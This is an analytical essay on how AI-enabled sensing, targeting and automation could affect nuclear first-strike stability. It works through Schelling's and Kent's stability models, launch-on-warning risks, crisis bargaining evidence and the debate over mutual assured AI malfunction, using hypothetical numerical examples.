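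Real plans can tolerate more failures than this, because a backup can replace a part that fails. Fearon accepts that an attacker could tolerate some minor equipment failures. Complicated operations also sometimes work the first time. The first crewed Moon landing, in 1969, had thousands of steps. But NASA had rehearsed most of them on earlier flights, including a descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, and it did not face an adversary trying to deceive it.

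Partial testing would weaken Fearon's argument in the same way. An attacker can test interceptors against its own missiles and practise launching its strikes. It can also test its tracking in peacetime without alerting the rival, by predicting where launchers will be and checking the predictions against later photographs or human sources. If the predictions were right for several years, leaders would have good reason to trust that part of the plan.

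Some parts of the attack would remain untested, and most of the uncertainty would come from them. Suppose an attacker has established that finding the weapons and hitting them each work 99 per cent of the time, but knows only that its attack on the rival's command network would work between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. If the plan needs all three, its chance of success is between 49 and 93 per cent. Further tests of the first two parts would hardly narrow that range. The rival's wartime deceptions and its leaders' decisions are similarly hard to test beforehand.

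AI would probably produce better simulations, which could help the attacker find mistakes in its plan. But a simulation contains only what its makers know or assume about the other side. Fearon argues that, without a real disarming strike for comparison, it would be hard to tell a better forecast from one that was merely more detailed. Two AI systems trained on the same intelligence might agree and both be wrong.

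The argument shows that leaders would lack a reliable probability, but not that they would refuse to act without one. Leaders have gone to war on poor estimates before. Many teams in the NC3 wargame planned to attack a rival's command systems even when they had no information about whether the attack would work. If an AI had been right about everything else for years, leaders might also trust it more than they should on the one question nobody could check.

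Winter-Levy gives a historical reason to doubt that leaders would strike. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but never used that advantage to attack it. American leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack, and they didn't want to start another war. The precedent is weaker than it seems because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet Union could not yet threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. A leader who feared that such a threat was imminent might decide differently.

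Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely, because few political aims would seem worth the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. A leader would then be comparing an unreliable estimate of whether an attack would succeed with an equally unreliable estimate of what would happen if they waited.

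## How the capability changes behaviour in a crisis

In a crisis, a leader who could attack a rival's ability to retaliate has to guess whether the rival is about to strike, and the rival has to guess too. Each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one, so a war could start that neither wanted. The danger grows with the advantage of striking first, which better sensing, conventional weapons, cyberattack and missile defence might all increase.

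### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In Thomas Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could build on each other even if both people reasoned carefully. He later included the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980).

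His first answer was that they could not. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth nothing. Both sides therefore prefer peace, but each has some chance, P, of attacking without good reason, perhaps because someone panics or makes a mistake. If P is 20 per cent for both sides and one side decides to wait, the other can expect 0.64 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so both wait. If P is 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

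Waiting is the better choice as long as P is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Fear of being attacked then gives neither side a further reason to attack, because each can see that the other has no sufficient reason to do so and knows that the other can see the same. If P is above that limit, war is certain even when only one side is unreliable, because its rival will attack in self-defence and the unreliable side will try to attack first.

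A capability that makes surprise more rewarding raises h. If h rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the highest tolerable P would fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. A state might therefore be safer if it could not surprise its rival. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

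All this assumes that both sides know the value of P and calculate correctly. Schelling found that fears do build on each other when the sides rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and adjusting it to make one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that becomes more afraid will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival lowers its own standard of evidence too.

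Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis is 2 per cent plus some fraction of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent if the fraction is one half, and at 20 per cent if it is nine-tenths. If the fraction reaches one, they keep rising until one side attacks. The fraction is likely to be higher for a state that would lose most of its forces in a first strike, because it has more to fear from missing a real attack.

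Both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence before acting, but neither can check whether the other does. Schelling points out that the standard of evidence depends on how long people will wait to be sure, which outsiders cannot learn by inspecting a radar. A threshold in an AI system's software would be at least as hard to inspect.

### Measuring the advantage of going first

Glenn Kent, who had led the 1964 study of damage limitation, tried to put numbers on this advantage in the 1980s. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and perhaps being struck. Kent and David Thaler then developed an index, which Kent sets out in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. The cost of a nuclear war to side A is

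C = D(A) + L × (1 − D(B)),

where D(A) is the fraction of what A values that the war destroys, and D(B) is the same for its enemy. L is the weight that A gives to leaving the enemy undamaged. Kent set it at 0.3, on the grounds that each side cares more about protecting itself than about hurting the other. The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

(A's cost going first / A's cost going second) × (B's cost going first / B's cost going second).

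The index is 1 when neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 when at least one side could avoid all losses by doing so.

The table shows a hypothetical case. Initially, whichever side strikes first suffers damage of 0.80 and inflicts 0.95. Side A then acquires a capability that would cut the damage from B's retaliation to 0.20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost going first | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.815 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.215 |
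| A's cost going second | 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 1.01 | 1.01 |
| A's ratio | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| B's cost going first | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| B's cost going second | 1.01 | 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 1.19 |
| B's ratio | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Index | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Most of the fall comes from A's new incentive to strike first, but B's ratio has fallen too. B's weapons have not changed, and B would suffer just as much as before if it struck first. But it now has more reason to do so, because it may lose the ability to retaliate if it waits.

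If neither side loses anything when peace holds, each ratio is also the chance of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. Before the change, this threshold was 81 per cent for both sides. Afterwards, it is only 21 per cent for A and 68 per cent for B. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at 30 per cent during a crisis, A now has a reason to strike. B can work this out, so it should expect an attack with near certainty, which gives it a reason to strike before A does. As in Schelling's result, once one side crosses its threshold, both have reason to attack.

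B's greater incentive in the table depends entirely on the value of L. If B cared only about damage to itself, L would be zero, because losing the ability to retaliate would not make that damage any worse. B's ratio would then stay at 0.84. B might still strike first, because A's new temptation to strike makes an attack on B more likely. The index does not include that likelihood.

### What the index leaves out

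Kent normally used the index to compare sets of forces, and did not claim that any particular score was safe. The index also does not measure how likely a crisis is, or what a dominant state might do short of war. If A were almost invulnerable whether it struck first or second, and B were defenceless either way, neither would gain by striking first. The index would then be close to 1, even though B would be at A's mercy.

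A high score may also conflict with other aims. The United States deterred a Soviet invasion of its NATO allies partly by making it seem that any war in Europe could escalate out of control. Kent accepted that removing the pressure to strike first would weaken this threat. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought this conflict between aims was much exaggerated, because the threat of a limited nuclear strike depends far more on the will to carry it out than on the number of missiles the strike would destroy.

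Davis objects to calculations of this kind mainly because leaders under extreme stress would probably not reason this way. He wrote short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, compared them with research on how people make mistakes, and built a model of the decision. In most of the routes he identified, leaders act out of desperation or fatalism. They come to believe, perhaps without evidence, that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy will almost certainly strike first if they don't, or that striking second would cost them their last hope of survival.

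Davis admits that nobody can test such a model against real decisions, and he also gives reasons for optimism. Political leaders, he says, are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, usually seek a range of advice, and place enormous value on avoiding even partial destruction of their country. But his work suggests that a better counterforce capability could do harm beyond its effect on the index. He wanted officials to constantly remind leaders that even a first strike could not limit the damage enough for the nation to survive, so striking second would be little worse. If advisers began to say that AI had made damage limitation possible, leaders would lose that reason to wait.

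### The dangerous middle of missile defence

Supporters of missile defence in the 1980s often argued that it would make a first strike less attractive. To test this claim, Kent and his colleagues measured each defence by the number of warheads it could remove from an attack.

In one hypothetical case, each superpower's defence could stop 3,800 warheads, but the Soviet Union had more of the accurate warheads that could destroy silos. If the Soviet Union struck first, it could reduce the American retaliation to 3,800 warheads, all of which its defence would stop. If the United States struck first, the Soviet defence would stop its attack on the silos, and 3,200 of the 7,000 Soviet warheads fired in return would get through. Kent called the Soviet position "conditional survival", because the country could survive only if it struck first, which gave it a powerful reason to attack even though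 the two defences were equal.

The researchers then calculated the index for many combinations of defences. It was fairly high when neither side had any, when both had very strong ones, and when only one side did. Kent called the area between these cases a "sinkhole", where the index fell as low as 0.4. There, each side's defence was too weak to stop a full attack but could stop much of what the other side had left after a first strike. Kent once showed a chart of these results to a senior official in the American missile-defence programme, who said "This is where we want to be" while pointing near the middle, where stability was lowest.

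Kent and Thaler concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles generally eroded first-strike stability. They thought a small defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without eroding stability, but the first phase of the American programme seemed to be larger than that.

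The safe level of missile defence depends on how many weapons the rival could fire after an attack. A defence able to stop twenty warheads would make little difference to Russia while hundreds of its warheads were likely to survive. It could matter a great deal to China or North Korea if AI-enabled targeting left either country with only twenty. A sensing programme and a defence programme that each seemed harmless could therefore be destabilising together.

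A state working towards a near-perfect defence would also have to pass through the dangerous intermediate stage. Very fast progress might shorten that stage, but it would also leave the rival less time for any response other than striking.

### Dispersing early

A state that fears for its forces can send them into hiding, prepare to fire them sooner, or let more people order their use. Kent's calculations showed that measures that make weapons harder to destroy, such as sending submarines to sea or mobile launchers out of their garrisons, make war less likely, although many people assume that any alert brings it closer. In the hypothetical case above, if dispersal restored B's retaliation from 0.20 to 0.80, A's ratio would rise back from 0.21 to 0.81.

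Dispersal takes time, and A might strike before it was complete. Kent therefore wanted both sides to disperse early in a crisis and to regard the other's dispersal as stabilising. By his account, some American commanders accepted the idea in principle but never really practised it. He thought it better still to keep forces survivable every day, so that nobody had to decide under pressure whether to disperse them.

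His result also assumes that the attacker cannot find the weapons once they disperse. If AI let A track launchers on the road, dispersal would alarm A without protecting B. B's leaders probably would not know whether A could do this. They might disperse the launchers anyway and prepare to fire, because they could no longer rely on hiding alone.

### Launching on warning

Launch on warning relies on sensors that can be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that it had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz cites the incident as the best-known case in which a machine's error nearly caused a nuclear war.

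A leader should believe a warning more readily if an attack already seemed likely. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (peacetime) | About 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | About 99% |

An alarm that an officer could safely dismiss in peacetime looks almost conclusive in a severe crisis. If the true chance of an attack before the alarm was 1 in 10,000 but leaders had put it at 1 in 100, the alarm would make them nearly certain of an attack when they should have thought it as likely as not. Leaders who overestimate a rival's first-strike capability could make this mistake.

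AI might help by recognising false alarms faster, and Horowitz accepts that this could give leaders more time to think. But a warning system would have no records of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulations. An enemy might also hack or deceive the system, and so might a third country or group that wanted to provoke a war between the two sides. Schelling had already noted that last danger in the age of radar.

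A human check may also be less reliable than it seems. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A watch officer who had seen an AI system be right for years might not overrule it the way Petrov overruled Oko.

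Launch on warning also works poorly against a nonnuclear attack. A large salvo of ballistic missiles gives a clear signal, but stealthy cruise missiles may give none, and a cyberattack on communications may look like an equipment failure. A state worried about such attacks would have to respond to vaguer signs, such as a radar failure or lost contact with several launchers. These would also occur by chance, so false alarms would be more common.

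Davis also warned that a policy of prompt launch, though meant to guarantee retaliation, could encourage preemption. In a real crisis, officers trained to launch promptly may doubt that they would have enough time to do so between the warning and the arrival of the missiles. They could then come to see striking first as the only way to carry out their orders.

### Letting more people decide

A state that fears decapitation or a cyberattack on its NC3 can authorize military commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. This makes an attack on the leadership much less useful. Some teams in the NC3 wargame delegated authority for that reason. Horowitz adds that AI may also lead states to delegate by speeding up conventional war, since leaders may fear losing before they can reach a decision.

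Delegation also gives more people the chance to make a mistake. If ten commanders could launch on their own, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 per cent. A lock that required two of them to agree would reduce that risk sharply, but it would make it easier for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating a few people.

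The commanders might also judge the situation differently from the national leadership. Schelling observes that a person with delegated authority can't necessarily make the decision a president would have made with a cabinet and advisers. Davis writes that commanders might see their job as carrying out a mission, such as destroying the enemy, and might have poorer information and advice than national leaders. Their information and advice would be worst after a successful attack on communications, which is when the delegated authority would take effect.

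### Threatening nuclear forces by accident

A state may set off these reactions without intending to attack anyone's nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that because nuclear and conventional forces share bases, satellites and communications, operations against one can endanger the other. He calls this entanglement. Horowitz likewise argues that even in a purely conventional war, an attacker might damage command systems that serve both kinds of force.

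Suppose a country has 200 similar-looking mobile launchers, 50 of which carry nuclear missiles. An enemy trying to destroy the conventional ones finds all 200 launchers and destroys 40 per cent of them. On average, it would destroy 20 nuclear launchers it did not intend to hit. The country's leaders would see only that they had lost 40 per cent of their nuclear launchers in a few days. A navy hunting attack submarines to protect its own ships could also sink missile submarines unintentionally.

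*Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Cochran, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the United States could reach most potential targets on the Chinese mainland with conventional long-range weapons. The targets for different military aims overlap so much that China might well think an attack was more escalatory than the United States intended.

They also studied wargames in which current and former American officials played out such a war. In most games, the players first used long-range weapons only to stop the invasion fleet, and generally turned to targets on the mainland after the war began to go badly. A shortage of anti-ship weapons added to the pressure to strike the mainland. Long-range strikes in the games were linked to several kinds of escalation that the players had not wanted.

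Wargames cannot establish how often this would happen in reality, and Cochran and colleagues note that American leaders have hesitated to bomb mainland China since before it had nuclear weapons. Their study also excludes cyberattack, which may be harder to interpret. The result of a missile strike on a launcher is clear, but a defender who finds an intruder in a shared network cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to read air-defence data, disable conventional forces or block a launch order.

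AI could increase the risk of destroying nuclear launchers by mistake by letting armed forces find and strike more targets each day. If the targeting system can't distinguish nuclear launchers from conventional ones, these mistakes will increase with the pace of the war, and political leaders will have less time to notice them. A more discriminating system could reduce them. But to avoid nuclear launchers reliably, the attacker would need to know which launchers were nuclear, and that knowledge would itself alarm its rival.

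### What each side believes

Until someone attacks, a first-strike capability affects a crisis only through what people believe about it. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that, for AI generally, stability depends less on how close a country is to a technical breakthrough than on what leaders believe and expect. He is discussing attacks on AI projects, but the editors apply the point to nuclear forces, as Geist and Lohn did earlier.

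In the hypothetical case above, suppose A has no special capability but B wrongly thinks it does. A's true ratio is 0.81, so A has little temptation to strike. B thinks the ratio is 0.21, so it expects an attack in a crisis that A regards as manageable. B then puts its forces on alert and delegates launch authority. Because A knows it isn't planning an attack, it may conclude that B is preparing one. A could say that it lacks the capability, but it would have no easy way to prove this.

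The opposite error is for A to overestimate its own capability. Horowitz expects confidence in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first, people overestimate it and trust it too much. After some failures, they trust it less than they should, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, because a government might take risks in a crisis if it believed AI had given it an advantage in surveillance. One of his examples is the American Patriot air-defence system. In 2003, its crews trusted its identification of friendly and hostile aircraft too much and fired on their own side. In the second stage, officers might ignore a system that had correctly recognised a false alarm.

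Horowitz acknowledges that the three stages are a plausible pattern, not a law. Armies can usually move beyond the first stage by using a weapon and finding out what goes wrong. Nobody will gain that experience with a disarming strike, so overconfidence in such a strike could last much longer than overconfidence in a drone or a missile.

### How fear affects the use of AI

Horowitz argues that a state's doubts about its ability to retaliate also affect how it uses AI. The state may decide that automated warning, or uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, are worth the risk of an accident. On this argument, AI makes a crisis more dangerous mainly when retaliatory forces already look weak.

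As evidence, he notes that American officials, who have good reason to trust their submarines, have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system, while Russia is developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo and has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. He also suggests that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation, but calls this an empirical question for the years ahead.

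Russia fits the argument less well than it first appears to. It has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, including submarines and mobile launchers, so by most outside estimates its ability to retaliate is not in doubt. Horowitz argues that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so depends more on its nuclear ones. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how secure a government feels, which is much harder to measure than its forces. He also argues that authoritarian governments may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, an explanation that would fit Russia equally well.

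Governments also have strong reasons to be careful about automation. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders are reluctant to give up control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States stated that it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. These motives make full automation unlikely in ordinary times, but they would be weaker for a government that expected to lose its leaders and its weapons within an hour.

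If Horowitz is right, an AI lead can create a feedback loop. One state's surveillance makes its rival less confident of being able to retaliate, so the rival automates part of its warning system. The first state then has to worry about a launch caused by a software error, which gives it another reason to consider striking first.

### Reasons for caution

Uncertainty can also restrain both sides. James Fearon, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, points out that if each side may have penetrated the other's computers, neither can be sure that its own forces will work as planned, which makes starting an attack riskier. He thinks this uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" if the two sides are about equally exposed.

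The index illustrates his point. Suppose both sides give A's new capability a 50 per cent chance of working. Retaliation falls to 0.20 if it works and stays at 0.80 if it fails, so A's average cost of going first is 0.515. Compared with the case where both sides are certain that the capability works, A's ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.51, B's ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.74, and the index rises from 0.15 to about 0.38. That is much better, but still far below the original 0.65.

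This result depends on leaders weighing good and bad outcomes evenly. Davis expected people in a crisis to focus on the worst case when rejecting an option and on the best case when they were desperate. If A's leaders thought only about success and B's only about disaster, both sides would act as though the capability were certain to work, and the uncertainty would restrain neither. Fearon notes that the restraint would also disappear if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while still disabling the other's.

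Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, regards uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got with AI would encourage miscalculation, so a faster and more open race might be safer. She and Fearon mostly describe different kinds of uncertainty. A state has reason to hold back if it doubts its own weapons, but reason to fear the worst if it cannot tell what its rival's weapons can do. AI is likely to increase both kinds of uncertainty, and it is hard to predict which would matter more.

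History gives some support to the optimists. Mueller considers the evidence strong that wars start because leaders decide to fight, not by accident. Even if that is true, a leader could decide to fight because of a false alarm. There have also been very few severe crises between nuclear powers, and none in which one side believed that the other could disarm it without using nuclear weapons. The record is therefore better evidence of leaders' general caution than of how they would act in such a crisis.

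The spread of conventional precision weapons may also have a benefit. In *Strategic stability and the proliferation of conventional precision strike*, Blagden (2020) uses Poland to argue that these weapons can help a state deter aggression by threatening the aggressor with greater losses. He calls the case for optimism "bounded", and also discusses the temptation to strike first and adversaries' wider fears.

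His argument matters because the risk of nuclear war depends on both how often crises occur and how dangerous each one is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe crisis in a given decade and a 1 per cent chance that such a crisis leads to a nuclear first strike. The combined risk is 0.1 per cent. If long-range missiles halve the chance of a crisis but make each one 1.5 times as dangerous, the risk falls to 0.075 per cent. If they make each crisis three times as dangerous, it rises to 0.15 per cent.

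Poland's missiles are more likely to fall into the first group. They could threaten the bases and supply lines Russia would need for an invasion but could destroy only a small part of its nuclear force. The balance would look worse if Russian planners counted them together with American and other allied missiles. It would also look worse if conventional weapons were aimed at a small arsenal, because a few hundred accurate missiles could threaten a much larger share of the target's ability to retaliate.

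## Coercion and preventive attack

A state that could disarm its rival might benefit without attacking. If both sides knew that the rival could no longer retaliate effectively, the stronger state could press harder in every dispute, and the weaker one might have to give way. If the weaker state anticipated this, it might attack the stronger state's AI projects before they produced the ability to disarm it.

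### Whether nuclear superiority brings bargaining power

Neither side in a nuclear crisis wants a war, so each tries to show that it will accept a greater risk of one. Suppose a state would gain the equivalent of s cities by winning the dispute and lose C cities in a war. Standing firm is better than giving way as long as the risk of war is below

s / (s + C).

Suppose a dispute is worth one city to each side, and in a war A would lose two cities and B twenty. A can tolerate a risk of war of up to 33 per cent and B only about 5 per cent, so B should back down first. But if the dispute concerns B's own territory and is worth ten cities to B, B's limit also rises to 33 per cent, and A's advantage disappears. Political scientists who think superiority matters emphasise the difference in how much each side would lose in a war, while their opponents emphasise the difference in how much the dispute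 is worth to each side.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) provides the main statistical evidence that nuclear superiority helps states achieve their aims in crises. Kroenig counted each pair of nuclear-armed states in a crisis twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its aims 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the state with fewer. The pattern held after Kroenig controlled for conventional strength. But several of the pairs come from the same crisis, so there are far fewer than 52 independent cases.

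In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) concluded nearly the opposite, that nuclear weapons gave states no advantage in using military threats to change another state's behaviour. They examined about 210 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and nonnuclear states about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation was that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory and that using them would have serious consequences for the threatener.

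The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig counted a state as successful if it got what it wanted in a crisis, even if it only kept what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Superiority could help a state defend the status quo but be of little use in changing it. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises against nonnuclear ones, which is the nearest statistical parallel to facing a disarmed rival.

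In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, David Logan (2022) reran two of the leading studies and found that the results depended on how he measured the nuclear balance. That is a serious problem here because most of this research relies on warhead counts, which would not reflect a nonnuclear ability to disarm a rival.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation also applies less well to nonnuclear weapons, because a threat to use them may be easier to believe. But making the threat would reveal the capability, and the rival could then begin countermeasures.

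### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and Moscow stopped pressing its demand for bases in the Turkish Straits. But over the same years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The airlift probably did more than the bombers to defeat the blockade.

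The US nuclear monopoly evidently did not let Washington dictate terms, but it was a weak version of the capability discussed here. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. Even a modern state that lost all its nuclear forces to a first strike might likewise retaliate with conventional attacks on its enemy's allies or bases.

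The early Cold War is better evidence about preventive attack. Some American officials wanted to fight the Soviet Union while the United States was still well ahead. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, had considered preventive war and rejected it. American officials later discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, in 1964, and again held back. In both cases, leaders chose not to attack a hostile state that was approaching a decisive weapon. But they expected the new nuclear power to be able to hurt the United States, not to disarm it. A government that expected to be disarmed might be less willing to hold back.

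### A nonnuclear threat as a deterrent

A few strategists have welcomed weapons of this kind. Paul Nitze, who had been the main author of NSC 68 half a century earlier, argued in *A Threat Mostly to Ourselves* (1999) that American conventional weapons had become accurate enough to replace nuclear ones. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear arsenal, even if no other country did.

The case for threatening a rival's nuclear forces with nonnuclear attack has three premises. The first is that the prospect of losing its arsenal would deter an aggressor. The second is that carrying out the threat would kill far fewer people than a nuclear attack and would not fill the upper atmosphere with smoke from burning cities. The third is that the attacked country would have too few weapons left to cause a catastrophe in return.

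The last premise is the weakest. Suppose that ordinary nuclear deterrence has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people, so the expected toll is a million deaths a year. Threatening a nonnuclear disarming strike could double the chance of war and still be the safer policy, as long as fewer than half the strikes failed and led to a full nuclear war, ignoring the much smaller number of people killed by successful strikes. That might be achievable against a very small arsenal, but the evidence on submarines and mobile launchers suggests that a strike on Russia would fail far more often.

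### Why a lagging state might attack first

A state that is behind in AI may fear that its rival will soon be able to disarm it. Whether an AI lead could really do so is doubtful, but the fear is enough to create a motive for preventive attack. The argument runs as follows:

- If the rival's AI project succeeds, the lagging state will lose its ability to retaliate.
- The rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit this, because nothing could hold it to the promise afterwards.
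- An attack now would stop the project or delay it long enough to matter.
- The expected cost of attacking is lower than the expected cost of waiting.

Let q be the chance that the project succeeds, L what the lagging state would then lose, e the share of that danger an attack would remove, and W the expected cost of the attack, including any war it starts. Attacking looks better than waiting if

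e × q × L > W.

The table sets L at 100 and uses hypothetical values for the rest.

| Action | Share of the danger removed (e) | Expected cost (W) | Worthwhile if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack on the project | 0.2 | 2 | 10% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.6 | 30 | 50% |

A government would probably turn to sabotage long before it was convinced enough to risk open war. The value of sabotage depends on what the government does with the time it gains. Delaying a project by six months does little to reduce the danger if the attacker is no closer to catching up when the delay ends.

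*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers three scenarios for such a war and judges its probability low in absolute terms. It judges a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is consistent with the formula, because a state that already had AGI might be able to limit its rival's retaliation, which would reduce W, but it is the reverse of the usual worry that the lagging state will attack.

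The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the RAND research, warns that people who advise governments may give leaders more reason to attack the better they explain how powerful AI might become.

The motive would be more dangerous in a war that had started for another reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Once American and Chinese forces were fighting, W would be much lower, because the war that an attack on data centres might have caused would already be under way.

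### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this motive into a form of deterrence. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence may decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with an AI system's training to physical attacks on data centres. They argued that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that governments should make the standoff more stable.

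Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, states the premises most clearly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States is ahead and assigns a probability to each premise, given that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
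| China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). So for every three cases in which MAIM works, about two would lead to an unresolved confrontation between nuclear powers.

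Delaney doubts the first premise mainly on the grounds that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. These estimates are about China, but Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, suggesting that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

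The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks, and a retaliatory force that is very likely to survive and succeed. They find that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this is irrelevant because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. They argue that a state can disrupt a threatening project without a force that would survive an attack, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

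That answer deals with attribution but leaves a more serious problem. Michael Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not become a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could launch a successful first strike. Under MAIM, each side is safe only if it can strike first and in time. This creates the pressure to strike first that theorists of crisis stability have long tried to remove.

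### Whether anyone could see the danger point

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Rehman and Mueller, had made several of these criticisms earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), their response to the original proposal. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leading state could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a response, or work in concealed or widely scattered data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM depends on observing rivals' progress and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

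Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, as the threshold for sabotage. This is more definite than "AGI", but AI already helps with AI research, and the change from helping to doing all of it may be gradual. A data centre running autonomous research may also look much like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

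The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence would require a level of AI progress that other states can detect and interrupt before it is too late. The length of a recursion is therefore crucial. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, while David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks it could take days or weeks. A rival that needs three months to notice a recursion and one more to act would have time to stop one that lasts a year, with eight months to spare, but not one that lasts six weeks.

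False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any given quarter that a rival has crossed the line. If spies detect 80 per cent of real crossings and wrongly report a crossing in 10 per cent of the other quarters, only about one alarm in seven is real. A government might accept those odds when deciding on a cyberattack, but surely not a missile strike.

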